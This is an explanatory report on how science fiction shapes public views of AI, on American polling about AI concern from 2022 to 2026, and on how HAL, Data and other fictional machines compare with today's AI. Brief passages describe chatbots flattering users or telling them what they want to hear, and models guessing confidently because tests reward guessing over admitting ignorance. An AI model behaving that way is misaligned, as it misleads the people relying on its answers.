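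Research on politics suggests that stories can change people's judgments in ways that critics do not foresee. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian fiction made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics, which is the harm people usually blame on it. A film about a robot dictatorship may therefore change what viewers think about dictatorship without changing what they think about robots.

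### What students in Budapest could imagine

Most of this research examines whether fiction convinces people. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked whether it might also affect people it doesn't convince, by limiting the futures they can picture. For example, a person can dismiss *The Terminator* as nonsense and still be unable to picture a different future.

Researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Half of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They left out students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in computing, because they wanted ordinary opinions. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

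The interviewers first asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most surveys combine these questions, so when a student describes a war against robots, the interviewer cannot tell whether the student is making a forecast or only repeating a plot from fiction.

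Students easily imagined bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and a humanity with nothing left to do. Many named a film without being asked, and *Terminator* was often the first thing they thought of. About a third of them used a title as shorthand and left the interviewer to infer the rest. One answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a distant negative future.

The students' descriptions of good futures were short and vague. Healthcare would be better, robots would do the dangerous jobs, and life would be more comfortable. Several students, imagining a century of progress, described something like a smart home or a robot vacuum cleaner with a few more functions, which would save them from washing the dishes. Very few mentioned a film, and those who did named *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, none of which is about a happy society. More than half of the students said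 that the bad future was easier to imagine.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. They say it exists because films have given people ready-made plots for disaster, with characters and turning points, but almost nothing comparable for success. One of the students suggested that films favor disaster because a future where everyone is content has little drama.

The students were much less gloomy when the interviewers asked about their expectations. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Nearly all the others thought it contained some truth, but greatly exaggerated. They thought the extreme scenarios were unlikely and a century or two away, while modest futures with helpful robots seemed achievable. A few reacted against the films' negativity and thought better of AI as a result. Kitzinger found something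 similar in Britain, where people used fiction to help them think but didn't mistake it for a forecast.

But the students also relied on fiction more than they realised. Of the eight who said that it had not influenced them, seven had brought up science fiction unprompted. Altogether 50 of the 60 did so, including some who never watch the genre and knew the plots from jokes on the internet. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," said one. If *Terminator* has affected nearly everyone, surveys that compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little or none will miss most of its effect.

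### What using a chatbot changed

In the first round of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Some had talked to Siri but did not regard it as real AI, so science fiction was their main source of ideas about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by software.

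Their ideas about creativity changed too. In the first round, students often assumed that machines would not make real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later, that assumption had almost disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over from artists. They could see AI-made pictures for themselves, so they did not need films to change their minds.

After using AI, some students felt that the films had been exaggerated, while others reasoned that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, the rest of the plot might follow. Experience also did little to close the imagination gap. In the second round, the good futures students imagined drew more on the AI they had used, so those futures looked much like the present.

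An earlier study by Ulrike Bruckenberger and others, which Pintér summarises, also suggests that people revise ideas from films when they have something real to compare them with. Films had raised people's expectations of robots and left some afraid of being replaced or enslaved. When the participants met a real robot built to find its way around a city, their expectations and fears moved closer to what it could do.

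Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that their sample of 60 students in one capital city cannot represent Hungary or the public in general. Young people have probably seen more dystopian stories than their grandparents, so the gap may be narrower among older people. The second round of 30 interviews was with different students, so part of the change over time may be a difference between two small groups.

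The study also does not show that films caused the gap. People, including film-makers and students, may find disasters easier to picture than happiness whatever they have watched. Researchers could test this by asking people about a technology that features in few films, such as new materials or better batteries, and seeing whether they still find bad futures so much easier to describe. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards through the steps that could lead to it. If people can describe good futures in detail after such an exercise, a lack of ready-made stories probably explains part of the gap.

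The gap could matter even if people's forecasts are sensible. Vicsek and Pinter argue that students who associate the dangers of AI with a distant robot war may feel less urgency about existing problems. They also suspect that people dismiss some real concerns because they sound like film plots. If so, the films might sometimes make the public less worried than it should be, the opposite of what the theory of direct influence predicts.

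### How large is the effect?

Pintér, who also co-wrote the interview study, concludes from the literature that science fiction gives lay people a frame of reference for thinking about AI. He finds that its influence is not a simple matter of cause and effect and varies with the news people follow, the conversations they have, their generation and their culture. He sees a contradiction between theoretical works, which tend to describe science fiction as a crude, frightening influence, and studies that question audiences, which mostly find a weaker and more complicated one. He also notes that experiments are scarce and that nobody has followed audiences over the long term.

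Comparing countries might help, because their traditions of fiction differ. One study in the review compared American and Chinese newspaper coverage of the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese papers were less likely to present the program as a threat. The researchers thought this was partly because Chinese science fiction has no tradition of stories in which AI ends the world. That would fit the greater enthusiasm for AI that pollsters find in China, but the two countries' newspapers differ in many other ways, including who controls them.

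For the average adult, continuing to watch science fiction probably has little effect on support for AI. In the 2020 panel, the estimated difference between people who watched it nearly every day and people who hardly watched it was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The margin of error runs from about a tenth of a point against AI to a quarter of a point in its favour. The study covered only six months and took place before chatbots, but a much larger effect over that period would probably have shown up.

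The timing also makes fiction an unlikely explanation for recent changes in opinion. American concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, and the films people remember cannot have changed much in one year. The release of ChatGPT fits the dates better. Fiction does not fit the longer record well either. Fast and Horvitz found that the *New York Times* linked AI with science fiction most often in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2*. Fear of losing control of AI was most common in its articles much later, when it linked AI with science fiction less often.

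Science fiction probably influences how people picture AI more than what they predict about it. Five in six of the Budapest students mentioned it unprompted, but only one in thirty thought it highly realistic. These pictures may matter most to people who have nothing else to base their ideas on, as was true of most of the students in 2021. Most Americans now use language models, so far fewer people rely on fiction alone for their idea of chatbots, but most still do for household robots, which hardly anyone has encountered.

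## Why has the public become more worried as AI has improved?

*Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (Tyson and Kikuchi, 2023) reported a 14-point jump in American concern about AI between Pew's surveys of mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. Whatever caused that jump must have been at work during those eight months, which rules out several popular explanations. Later events can explain only later changes, some of which appear in McClain and Park's results by age but not in the national figure, which has been flat since 2023.

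| Age | Concerned, 2022 | Concerned, 2023 | Concerned, 2024 | Concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 among people under 30. So there are two increases to explain, one in 2023 across all ages and one since 2024, mostly among the young.

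### First contact with chatbots

ChatGPT came out about two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey, so its release fits the timing of the rise in concern, but few people had tried it when concern jumped. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2023 only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, and 27% had heard nothing about it. Concern also rose by 16 points that year among people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots least even now. Most of the newly worried had not used a chatbot, so they must have been reacting to what they had heard about chatbots.

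The public heard alarming warnings from inside the industry. In March 2023 Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's surveys cannot separate the effect of these warnings from the effect of the chatbot.

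Concern about AI has not kept rising as people have heard more about it. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33% between the two surveys, and then to 48% by February 2026, while the share using ChatGPT climbed to 44%. Concern barely changed in those later years. In 2026, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect it to harm society (39%) as people who had heard a little (41%). Chatbots therefore seem to have raised concern once, when they arrived. They probably showed people that a machine could write and converse, which many had thought only humans could do, and later news seems to have changed fewer minds.

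### Fear for jobs

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a survey it calls the Public Record. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over, from every state, how much each of 20 possible harms from AI worried them. Job loss worried 64%, and it was the most common fear in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi.

The 64% is generous because it includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale. YouGov also drew the respondents from its own opt-in panel, and a large sample does not correct for that. Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population, but it also sells AI. The comparisons between groups are more useful here than the overall level. Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) worried about jobs almost equally. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried than people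 with a high-school education or less, which fits a fear of language models, since they do the kind of office work that graduates do.

The fear of losing jobs to AI is older than chatbots. McClain and Park note that job loss was already a leading reason for concern in 2021, and the opening of Pew's March 2022 report, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, mentions it along with privacy and the prospect that AI might surpass human skills. This fear could still help explain a new jump in concern if something made it more believable. People who had heard for years that robots would take their jobs could, in 2023, watch a program write a passable business letter. This explanation is plausible, but Pew's figures on expected job losses begin only in 2024, so they cannot confirm it.

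The evidence is better for the second increase. From 2024 to 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points among people under 30, eight among those aged 30 to 49, five among those 65 and over, and three among those aged 50 to 64. Changes in concern follow the same order, with a rise of 16 points, a rise of four, no change and a fall of nine, respectively. Four age groups are few, and general pessimism could have raised both figures. Still, people under 30 have good reason to think about jobs, since many are looking for their first. Berkowitz mentions an August 2026 survey of young adults in which more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Respondents can't always know why an employer let someone go, but believing that AI was the reason is enough to worry them.

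Expecting job losses does not always make people gloomy about AI in general. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) takes its title from the main result of a Pew survey of 37 countries, but overall concern about AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, only Italy matched the American level of concern, while 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Yet in an earlier international poll, South Koreans were among the people most worried about AI replacing them at work. They may trust that the gains will reach them, or they may think the gains are worth the risk.

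### Fear of losing skills and company

People name different fears when a survey doesn't give them a list. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's risks to society and explain their rating in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) sorts the answers of the 57% who rated the risks high. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other misuse.

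Job loss ranks first when people choose from Anthropic's list, with "cognitive dependency" second at 56%, but it ranks below lost skills when people answer Pew's question in their own words. The questions also differ, since Pew asked about risks to society and Anthropic asked what worried people personally.

In Elon University's May 2026 poll, 69% of adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. When Rainie and Anderson had respondents choose between two statements, 64% chose the one saying AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% chose the one saying it would free people to find greater purpose. But the chatbot users in the same poll mostly reported good effects on themselves. Among them, 42% said their critical thinking had improved and 8% said it had got worse. For motivation to learn new skills, the figures were 52% and 5%.

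The public's fear of AI is largely about the future or about other people. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI disappeared tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not. The people most dependent on AI are apparently not the ones worrying about dependency. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally.

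The fear may still be justified, because people are poor judges of their own thinking and may not notice that they have lost a skill through lack of practice until they need it. But some users do notice a change. In an Elon University survey, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 51% felt they were being lazy at least some of the time.

Pollsters asked little about this fear before 2025, so nobody can say how much it contributed to the 2023 jump, but it fits the later rise in worry among young people. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of people under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 58% and 40%. Young adults also use chatbots the most and are the least sure that chatbots do them good. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 25% of them said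 chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. In every older group, clearly more people said chatbots helped than hurt.

### Companies, products and data centres

Only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the smallest share for any institution listed. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. The result is unflattering to Anthropic's own industry, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

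Distrust of this kind helps to explain why concern is high, but it can't by itself explain why concern has risen, because the distrust has not grown. In Pew's surveys, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026. Distrust may still affect how people take bad news. Most people seem to doubt the companies' intentions more than their abilities. In the Elon poll, 39% expected technology companies to be extremely or very effective in helping people adapt to AI, a higher share than for universities, schools or employers.

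Another complaint is that companies have pushed AI into products whose users never asked for it. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results for all American users in May 2024, almost a year after concern had jumped. Pew's respondents did not feel surrounded by AI during the jump, either. The share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day was 28% in December 2022 and 22% in February 2024. It rose only later, to 36% in early 2026. (These are impressions, and people often use AI without noticing.)

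Resentment at having no choice may well matter more now. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61% between 2024 and 2025. Overall concern fell by a point over the same year, so many people who began to want more control were probably already worried or did not become more worried as a result.

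Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, are a newer grievance. The October 2026 Ipsos poll found about two-thirds of Americans opposed to building more of them. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 49% opposed a new data centre in their own area and 21% supported one. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* notes that Republicans view data centres more favourably than Democrats do but are still more likely to oppose them than to support them.

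The dispute over data centres reached most voters in 2025 and 2026, so it can't explain the rise in worry in 2023. It may have added to the more recent worsening of opinion in Gallup's figures, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may still object to a nearby data centre because of the noise or the electricity bill. Only 14% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs.

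### Publicized incidents

By 2025 newspapers were regularly reporting suicides and psychotic episodes among people who had talked at length with chatbots. According to Tech Brew (2025), such stories led the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, to open an inquiry into chatbots sold as companions. The main rise in public concern came before these stories, and national concern hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 as they spread. But they may have affected younger people, whose concern rose by eight points in that year.

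People worry about the kinds of harm that make news. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, the most widely feared consequence was AI breaking into secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk. Job loss was second at 65%, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. One poll cannot show whether the fear of hacking is new. Pew's last measurement dates from June 2026, so later events cannot have influenced it.

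### Party politics

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI among Democrats rose from 31% to 46%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Concern in the country as a whole also rose by 15 points, so it must have risen by about as much among Republicans. Partisan politics rarely affects both parties equally, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

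Since then the parties have moved in opposite directions. Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, at 59%. By 2025 their share had fallen to 50% and Democrats' had risen to 51%, and by June 2026 the share was seven points higher among Democrats. The reversal is larger on regulation. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. Donald Trump, a Republican, returned to the presidency between the two surveys, and many respondents were probably judging the government more than its AI policy.

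The same partisan split has opened over AI companies. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to lack confidence in them, but in 2026, 65% of Democrats did, compared with 53% of Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar divergence in a poll about companies' reputations and links it to the administration's support for AI and loosening of federal oversight.

The two shifts largely cancelled out, so party politics has changed who worries about AI more than it has changed how many people worry. Party politics may also explain some of the rise among young adults, who tend to lean Democratic. AI remains less partisan than most issues in American politics. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Italians were as concerned as Americans in 2025, which suggests that Americans' concern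 isn't only a reaction to their president.

### Why users worry less than non-users

In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Anthropic suggests two ways experience could reduce this worry. Regular users may learn to use AI to help with their jobs, so that it seems less likely to replace them, or they may discover how much it still gets wrong.

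The gap could also arise because worried people avoid AI. In February 2026, Pew asked people who did not use chatbots why. A lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about their personal data for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%. Two-thirds said they were unlikely to start within a year. Pew did not offer fear for one's job as a reason, but someone who sees chatbots as a threat to their profession could easily have chosen "not interested".

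Some of Anthropic's results favour this second reading. People who used AI daily at work were also 16 points less worried about dependency, the same gap as for jobs. The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, including terrorism and surveillance. Using AI for everyday tasks teaches people little about terrorism, so a general difference in outlook would explain the pattern better. Anthropic thinks this is probably the reason. Nearly two-thirds of these heavy users described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

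Groups that use chatbots more are not consistently less worried about AI. Asian Americans use chatbots more than other groups and are the only group in which more people expect AI to affect them positively than negatively. Young adults also use chatbots heavily, yet they are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Women and men are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but 33% of women and 27% of men expect AI to affect them negatively. If using chatbots does reassure people, other influences can outweigh that effect.

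National trends do not settle whether using AI reduces worry either. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. Even if using AI accounted for the whole 16-point gap, that rise would have lowered national worry by only about four points (26% of 16), and rising fears elsewhere could have hidden a fall that small. Researchers could find out by interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI, as Brewer and colleagues did for science fiction, or, better still, by also giving some of them access at random.

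### Is the worry disappointment?

Someone might answer "more concerned than excited" because she is disappointed that AI does less than she expected, or because she fears its effects, in which case she may think it does a great deal. The disappointed person would want the next model to be better, while the fearful one might prefer that nobody built it.

Most of the evidence suggests that people are worried about AI's effects. A program has to work fairly well before it can take jobs, weaken people's skills or leave them without a purpose. In a survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 36% of people said that what they had heard about AI made it out to be a smaller deal than it really is, and 21% said a bigger one. In the Elon poll, 56% of users thought that AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight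 in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People would have little reason to want either if they thought AI was failing.

Anthropic's survey listed 14 kinds of work and asked how well AI could do each one today and how much AI people wanted in their own jobs. Three-quarters said AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI in that part of their own work. Even if the quarter who thought AI was worse than people at research all wanted none, at least another fifth of respondents must have thought it was at least as good and still not wanted it.

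Some users are also dissatisfied with chatbots. In the Elon poll, 51% of users had abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed badly, and two-thirds checked chatbots' answers against other sources. But many who abandoned one had another to use, since about four in ten adults had used two or more chatbots in the past week. Non-users who distrust the answers are a clearer example of people who think AI doesn't work, though many may never have tried it, and those who expected nothing from it can't have been disappointed.

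Several survey answers could reflect worry that AI works badly or worry that it works well. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Most were open to AI in some medical tasks if a human reviewed the result. Patients may want that review because they think the software makes mistakes, or because they want a person to be responsible for the decision even if the software makes none. Worry about false information can mean that chatbots get facts wrong, but one of Pew's respondents was worried that "AI can create misinformation a lot faster than people can", which is a complaint about how well AI works.

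Across Anthropic's 14 tasks, the better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to have it involved in their own work. Better AI should therefore win more users, but it can also frighten them. An analyst who sees a new model do her research well may start to rely on it and also begin to wonder how long her employer will need her.

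## How do fiction's thinking machines compare with today's AI?

How well today's AI compares with fiction's thinking machines depends on the ability, and the abilities arrived in an order that few writers foresaw. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, calculates faster than anyone else on the ship but spends years trying to understand jokes. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it could write a joke on almost any subject but often got long multiplication wrong.

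### HAL in 1997 and in 2026

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel version of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL starts work on 12 January 1997. To mark the date, David Stork, chief scientist at a Ricoh research centre in California, asked specialists to compare HAL's abilities with those of real computers. Their essays appeared as *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1997). The middle column of the table gives their verdicts.

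| HAL's ability | As judged in 1997 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Computers beat all but a few dozen grandmasters | A program on a phone beats every human player |
| Hearing speech | Good if the speaker pauses between words or keeps to one subject | Programs follow ordinary continuous speech |
| Speaking | Adequate for single words and short phrases, unnatural in whole sentences | Voices that listeners can mistake for human ones |
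| Reading lips | A help to speech recognition in noisy rooms, but far below HAL | A research system beat a professional on BBC footage in 2016 |
| Describing what it sees | Perhaps one of the last mental tasks computers will master | Leading chatbots describe almost any photograph |
| Language and common sense | Far short of HAL | Conversation on almost any subject, with some confident errors |
| Planning | Hard even when the task is to stack blocks | Agents finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more |
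| Reliability | Hardware fit for a long space mission, software not | Hardware rarely fails, but language models still make errors that are hard to predict |
| Emotion | Programs recognise a few facial expressions; real feeling is an open question | Chatbots identify emotions in text and voices; most experts hold that they feel none |

In 1997, Stork concluded that computers had matched HAL on tasks that could be narrowly defined but fell far short on open-ended ones such as conversation. He suspected that a computer able to describe any scene in words would come very late, and this has proved the least accurate of his forecasts. In Wurth's *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality* (1997), a newspaper interview, he said that computers were very good at chess but still could not reliably recognise a hand.

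Lip-reading is the one ability in which HAL may still be ahead. HAL watches the astronauts' mouths through a window and learns that they plan to disconnect it. Clarke thought this was the only implausible scene in the film, and a professional lip-reader who tried it at Stork's request could not make out the words.

Even the people who built the machines misjudged what an ability required. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, wrote in Stork's book that strong chess players would always have a chance until computers could reason. A few months later Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, mostly by searching up to 200 million positions a second. Many experts had thought that chess at that level needed humanlike intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stone that after the match people decided chess had not required intelligence after all. Researchers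 call this the AI effect.

Garfinkel (1997), in *2001 Double Take*, went through HAL's abilities for the magazine *Wired* and put a date on most of them. He expected computers to recognise speech as well as HAL by 2001, which was too early. He expected language understanding and common sense to take 10 to 30 years, and ChatGPT appeared almost 26 years later. Marvin Minsky, who had advised Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, expected a HAL in 4 to 400 years, according to Hubbard (1997) in *Review of HAL's Legacy*. That range is so wide that his prediction is harder to prove wrong. Yee (1997), in another review of *HAL's Legacy*, thought that the film's errors about AI were the field's errors, since Clarke and Kubrick had believed what the scientists told them.

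### Programmed, awakened or trained

Fictional thinking machines mostly originate in one of two ways. Either an inventor builds one complete, as with Data, or a computer grows so large that it becomes conscious, as Mike does in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). Clarke's novel is closer to what happened. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001) quotes a passage in which researchers of the 1980s learn to generate neural networks "automatically" and so grow artificial brains much as human brains develop. HAL then learns English in a few weeks of "electronic childhood".

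In 1997, experts proposed different ways to build a machine like HAL. Douglas Lenat and his staff had spent more than 13 years typing common sense into a database called Cyc, which by then held over two million statements, including that dead people stay dead. With such knowledge, a program could work out that Fred is the one flying in the sentence "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zürich." The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (republished in 2020), estimated that entering all of HAL's knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries. He favored Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was meant to learn as a child does, by handling things and meeting people. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech-recognition software, proposed scanning a human brain and copying it.

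Language models learned such common-sense facts from text. A model predicts the next word better if its predictions fit a world in which mountains stay put, so training pushes it toward those predictions without anyone entering the fact by hand. Lenat expected computers to learn from books eventually, but only after people had entered enough common sense for them to begin.

It now looks doubtful that the lack of a real HAL in 1997 was "basically just an accident," as Stephen Wolfram, the founder of a mathematical software company, told guests at a birthday celebration for HAL in Illinois (Wolfram, *HAL Isn't Here?*, 1997). Neural networks already existed, but Kurzweil estimated that the best machines for running them were ten million times slower than a brain, and far less text was available in digital form than today.

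### One writer's ranking of the stories

Some stories came closer to today's AI than any film did. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) listed fifteen main features of how AI actually developed and gave well-known works up to five points for how well they had anticipated each one. The features fall into three categories. Creation covers how people make the AI, for example whether it learns from data and from human feedback. Capabilities covers what it can do, including language, creative work and research, and how uneven its abilities are. Deployment covers how companies sell it, how people use it and what it does to society. Yu converted the points to a score out of ten for each category and an overall score out of 100.

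| Work | Creation | Capabilities | Deployment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
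| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Chiang's novella is about a company that sells digital pets that owners have to teach. The staff spend years training and correcting the pets, but the company fails, the platform they run on becomes outdated, and their keepers look for money to move them to a new one. Yu considers this the closest account of the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI. The novella's training method is less like today's, because the pets grow up slowly, one by one, and nobody trains a single large model on a huge amount of text. In Liu's story, a researcher does train a program on a large body of human writing, but language models already existed by 2020, so Liu had less to foresee.

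In Heinlein's 1966 novel, Mike, the computer that runs the Moon's services, knows more than eleven thousand jokes but cannot tell which are funny. A technician called Mannie offers to sort them into groups, such as those that are funny once and those that are always funny, so that Mike can work out the rule. Mannie's friend Wyoh marks the same jokes separately. Mike learns from people's ratings because nobody can write the rule down, and developers now teach chatbots which answers people prefer in broadly the same way. When the two raters disagree, Mike tends to side with Wyoh, the newcomer. Yu suspects Mike of telling her what she wants to hear, which is a common complaint about chatbots.

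The scores are Yu's own judgment. He picked the features with hindsight, and another reader might give Mike a three where he gives a five. The ranking also depends on the weights. The published totals fit a formula in which creation counts for about 40%, capabilities for 35% and deployment for 25%. With equal weights, *Avogadro Corp*, a thriller about software that improves people's emails, would overtake the three works directly above it. Yu does not think prediction is the point of science fiction, and agrees with Ursula Le Guin that the genre is "descriptive".

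### Why fluent language came first

Data reasons faultlessly but struggles with the human side of conversation. He avoids contractions, a comedian fails to teach him to be funny, and he has no emotions until he installs an emotion chip in the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994). HAL has both logic and charm, but fictional machines usually master logic first, as Data does. Writers were extending the computers they knew. A computer of 1968 could add a column of figures without error but could not hold a conversation, so warmth and wit looked like the last things a machine would acquire.

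For decades, real programs developed in the same order. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, apparently from around 2000, describes a contest in which judges typed questions to an unseen partner and guessed whether it was a person. The author, one of the judges, asked a program how it felt about declawing cats. "Guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers," it replied. The programs fell back on prepared phrases because their makers could not write rules for everything a person might ask.

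When developers began to train programs on text, skill with language started to come before skill at reasoning, partly because of the exercises available. A program can try to predict each word in a book and check its guess against the actual word, so written language provides trillions of exercises with known answers. Reasoning has no such supply, since people tend to publish their conclusions and leave out most of the steps that led to them.

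The other reason is that small mistakes matter less in prose than in calculations or proofs. Dozens of words could follow "The weather was", and a paragraph with one slightly wrong word is still a good paragraph. A calculation or a proof usually allows only a few correct next steps, and one false step can ruin everything after it. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its errors, it will complete a ten-step argument correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred-step argument about 37% of the time. The early chatbots wrote with the same assurance whether or not their reasoning was sound.

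Developers have since closed much of this gap by training models on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check millions of attempts. This training also makes a model more likely to recheck its own steps. Reasoning has become reliable more slowly on questions such as whether to leave a job, because no program can grade the advice. The person asking also has no quick way to tell good advice from bad.

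The part of today's AI that most resembles Star Trek's Data is the conventional computer it runs on, which still provides the exact logic that fiction gave its androids. An agent that needs to multiply two large numbers, for example, can write a short program and have ordinary software run it.

### Errors, and knowing about them

HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake and that all are "foolproof and incapable of error". Dennett calls this the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name comes from "heuristic", which refers to rules of thumb. A program that uses them saves time by leaving possibilities unexamined, so it must sometimes miss the right one. Alan Turing had argued in the 1940s that a machine that is never wrong cannot also be intelligent.

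HAL may even make an early error in the film, during its chess game with the astronaut Frank Poole. It announces a winning line but says "Queen to Bishop three" where it should say six. Campbell, who tracked down the game, could not tell whether Kubrick had planted the slip or overlooked it. Poole glances at the board, misses the mistake and resigns, taking HAL's word for the checkmate. Today's users are warier, since most of those in the Elon University poll said they checked chatbots' answers.

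In Star Trek, Data says when he lacks information, and the Enterprise's computer reports when it cannot comply or needs more data. *What Star Trek got wrong about AI (so far)*, a short unsigned summary on thenote.app, contrasts that computer, which answers only what it is asked, with chatbots that flatter their users and offer more than they asked for.

The difference follows from how the programs work. A database either contains a record or does not, so a computer that looks things up can report that it found nothing. A language model always has a most probable next word, even when asked about a person who never existed. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued in 2025 that testing makes this worse, because most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that gives that answer. Mitchell points to another cause. Babies learn by acting on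 the world and seeing what happens, while a language model receives text passively and gets little feedback from reality about what is true.

HAL is worse than a chatbot at admitting errors. In his novel, Clarke compares HAL to a neurotic who cannot observe his own symptoms and would deny them. A chatbot will usually admit an error when a user points it out, though it may also admit to one it has not made.

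### One Data and many copies

Data is nearly unique, and much of his story depends on it. In the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", a scientist wants to take him apart to learn how to build more, and a hearing has to decide whether Data may refuse. Captain Picard wins the case by arguing that thousands of Datas would be a race, and that owning them would be slavery.

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers in a file, and the company that owns it can run as many copies as it has computers for. Dennett anticipated this when he wrote that once engineers had finished one HAL, they could duplicate it by the thousands as easily as compact discs. More than a billion people now use AI, and a small number of models serve most of them.

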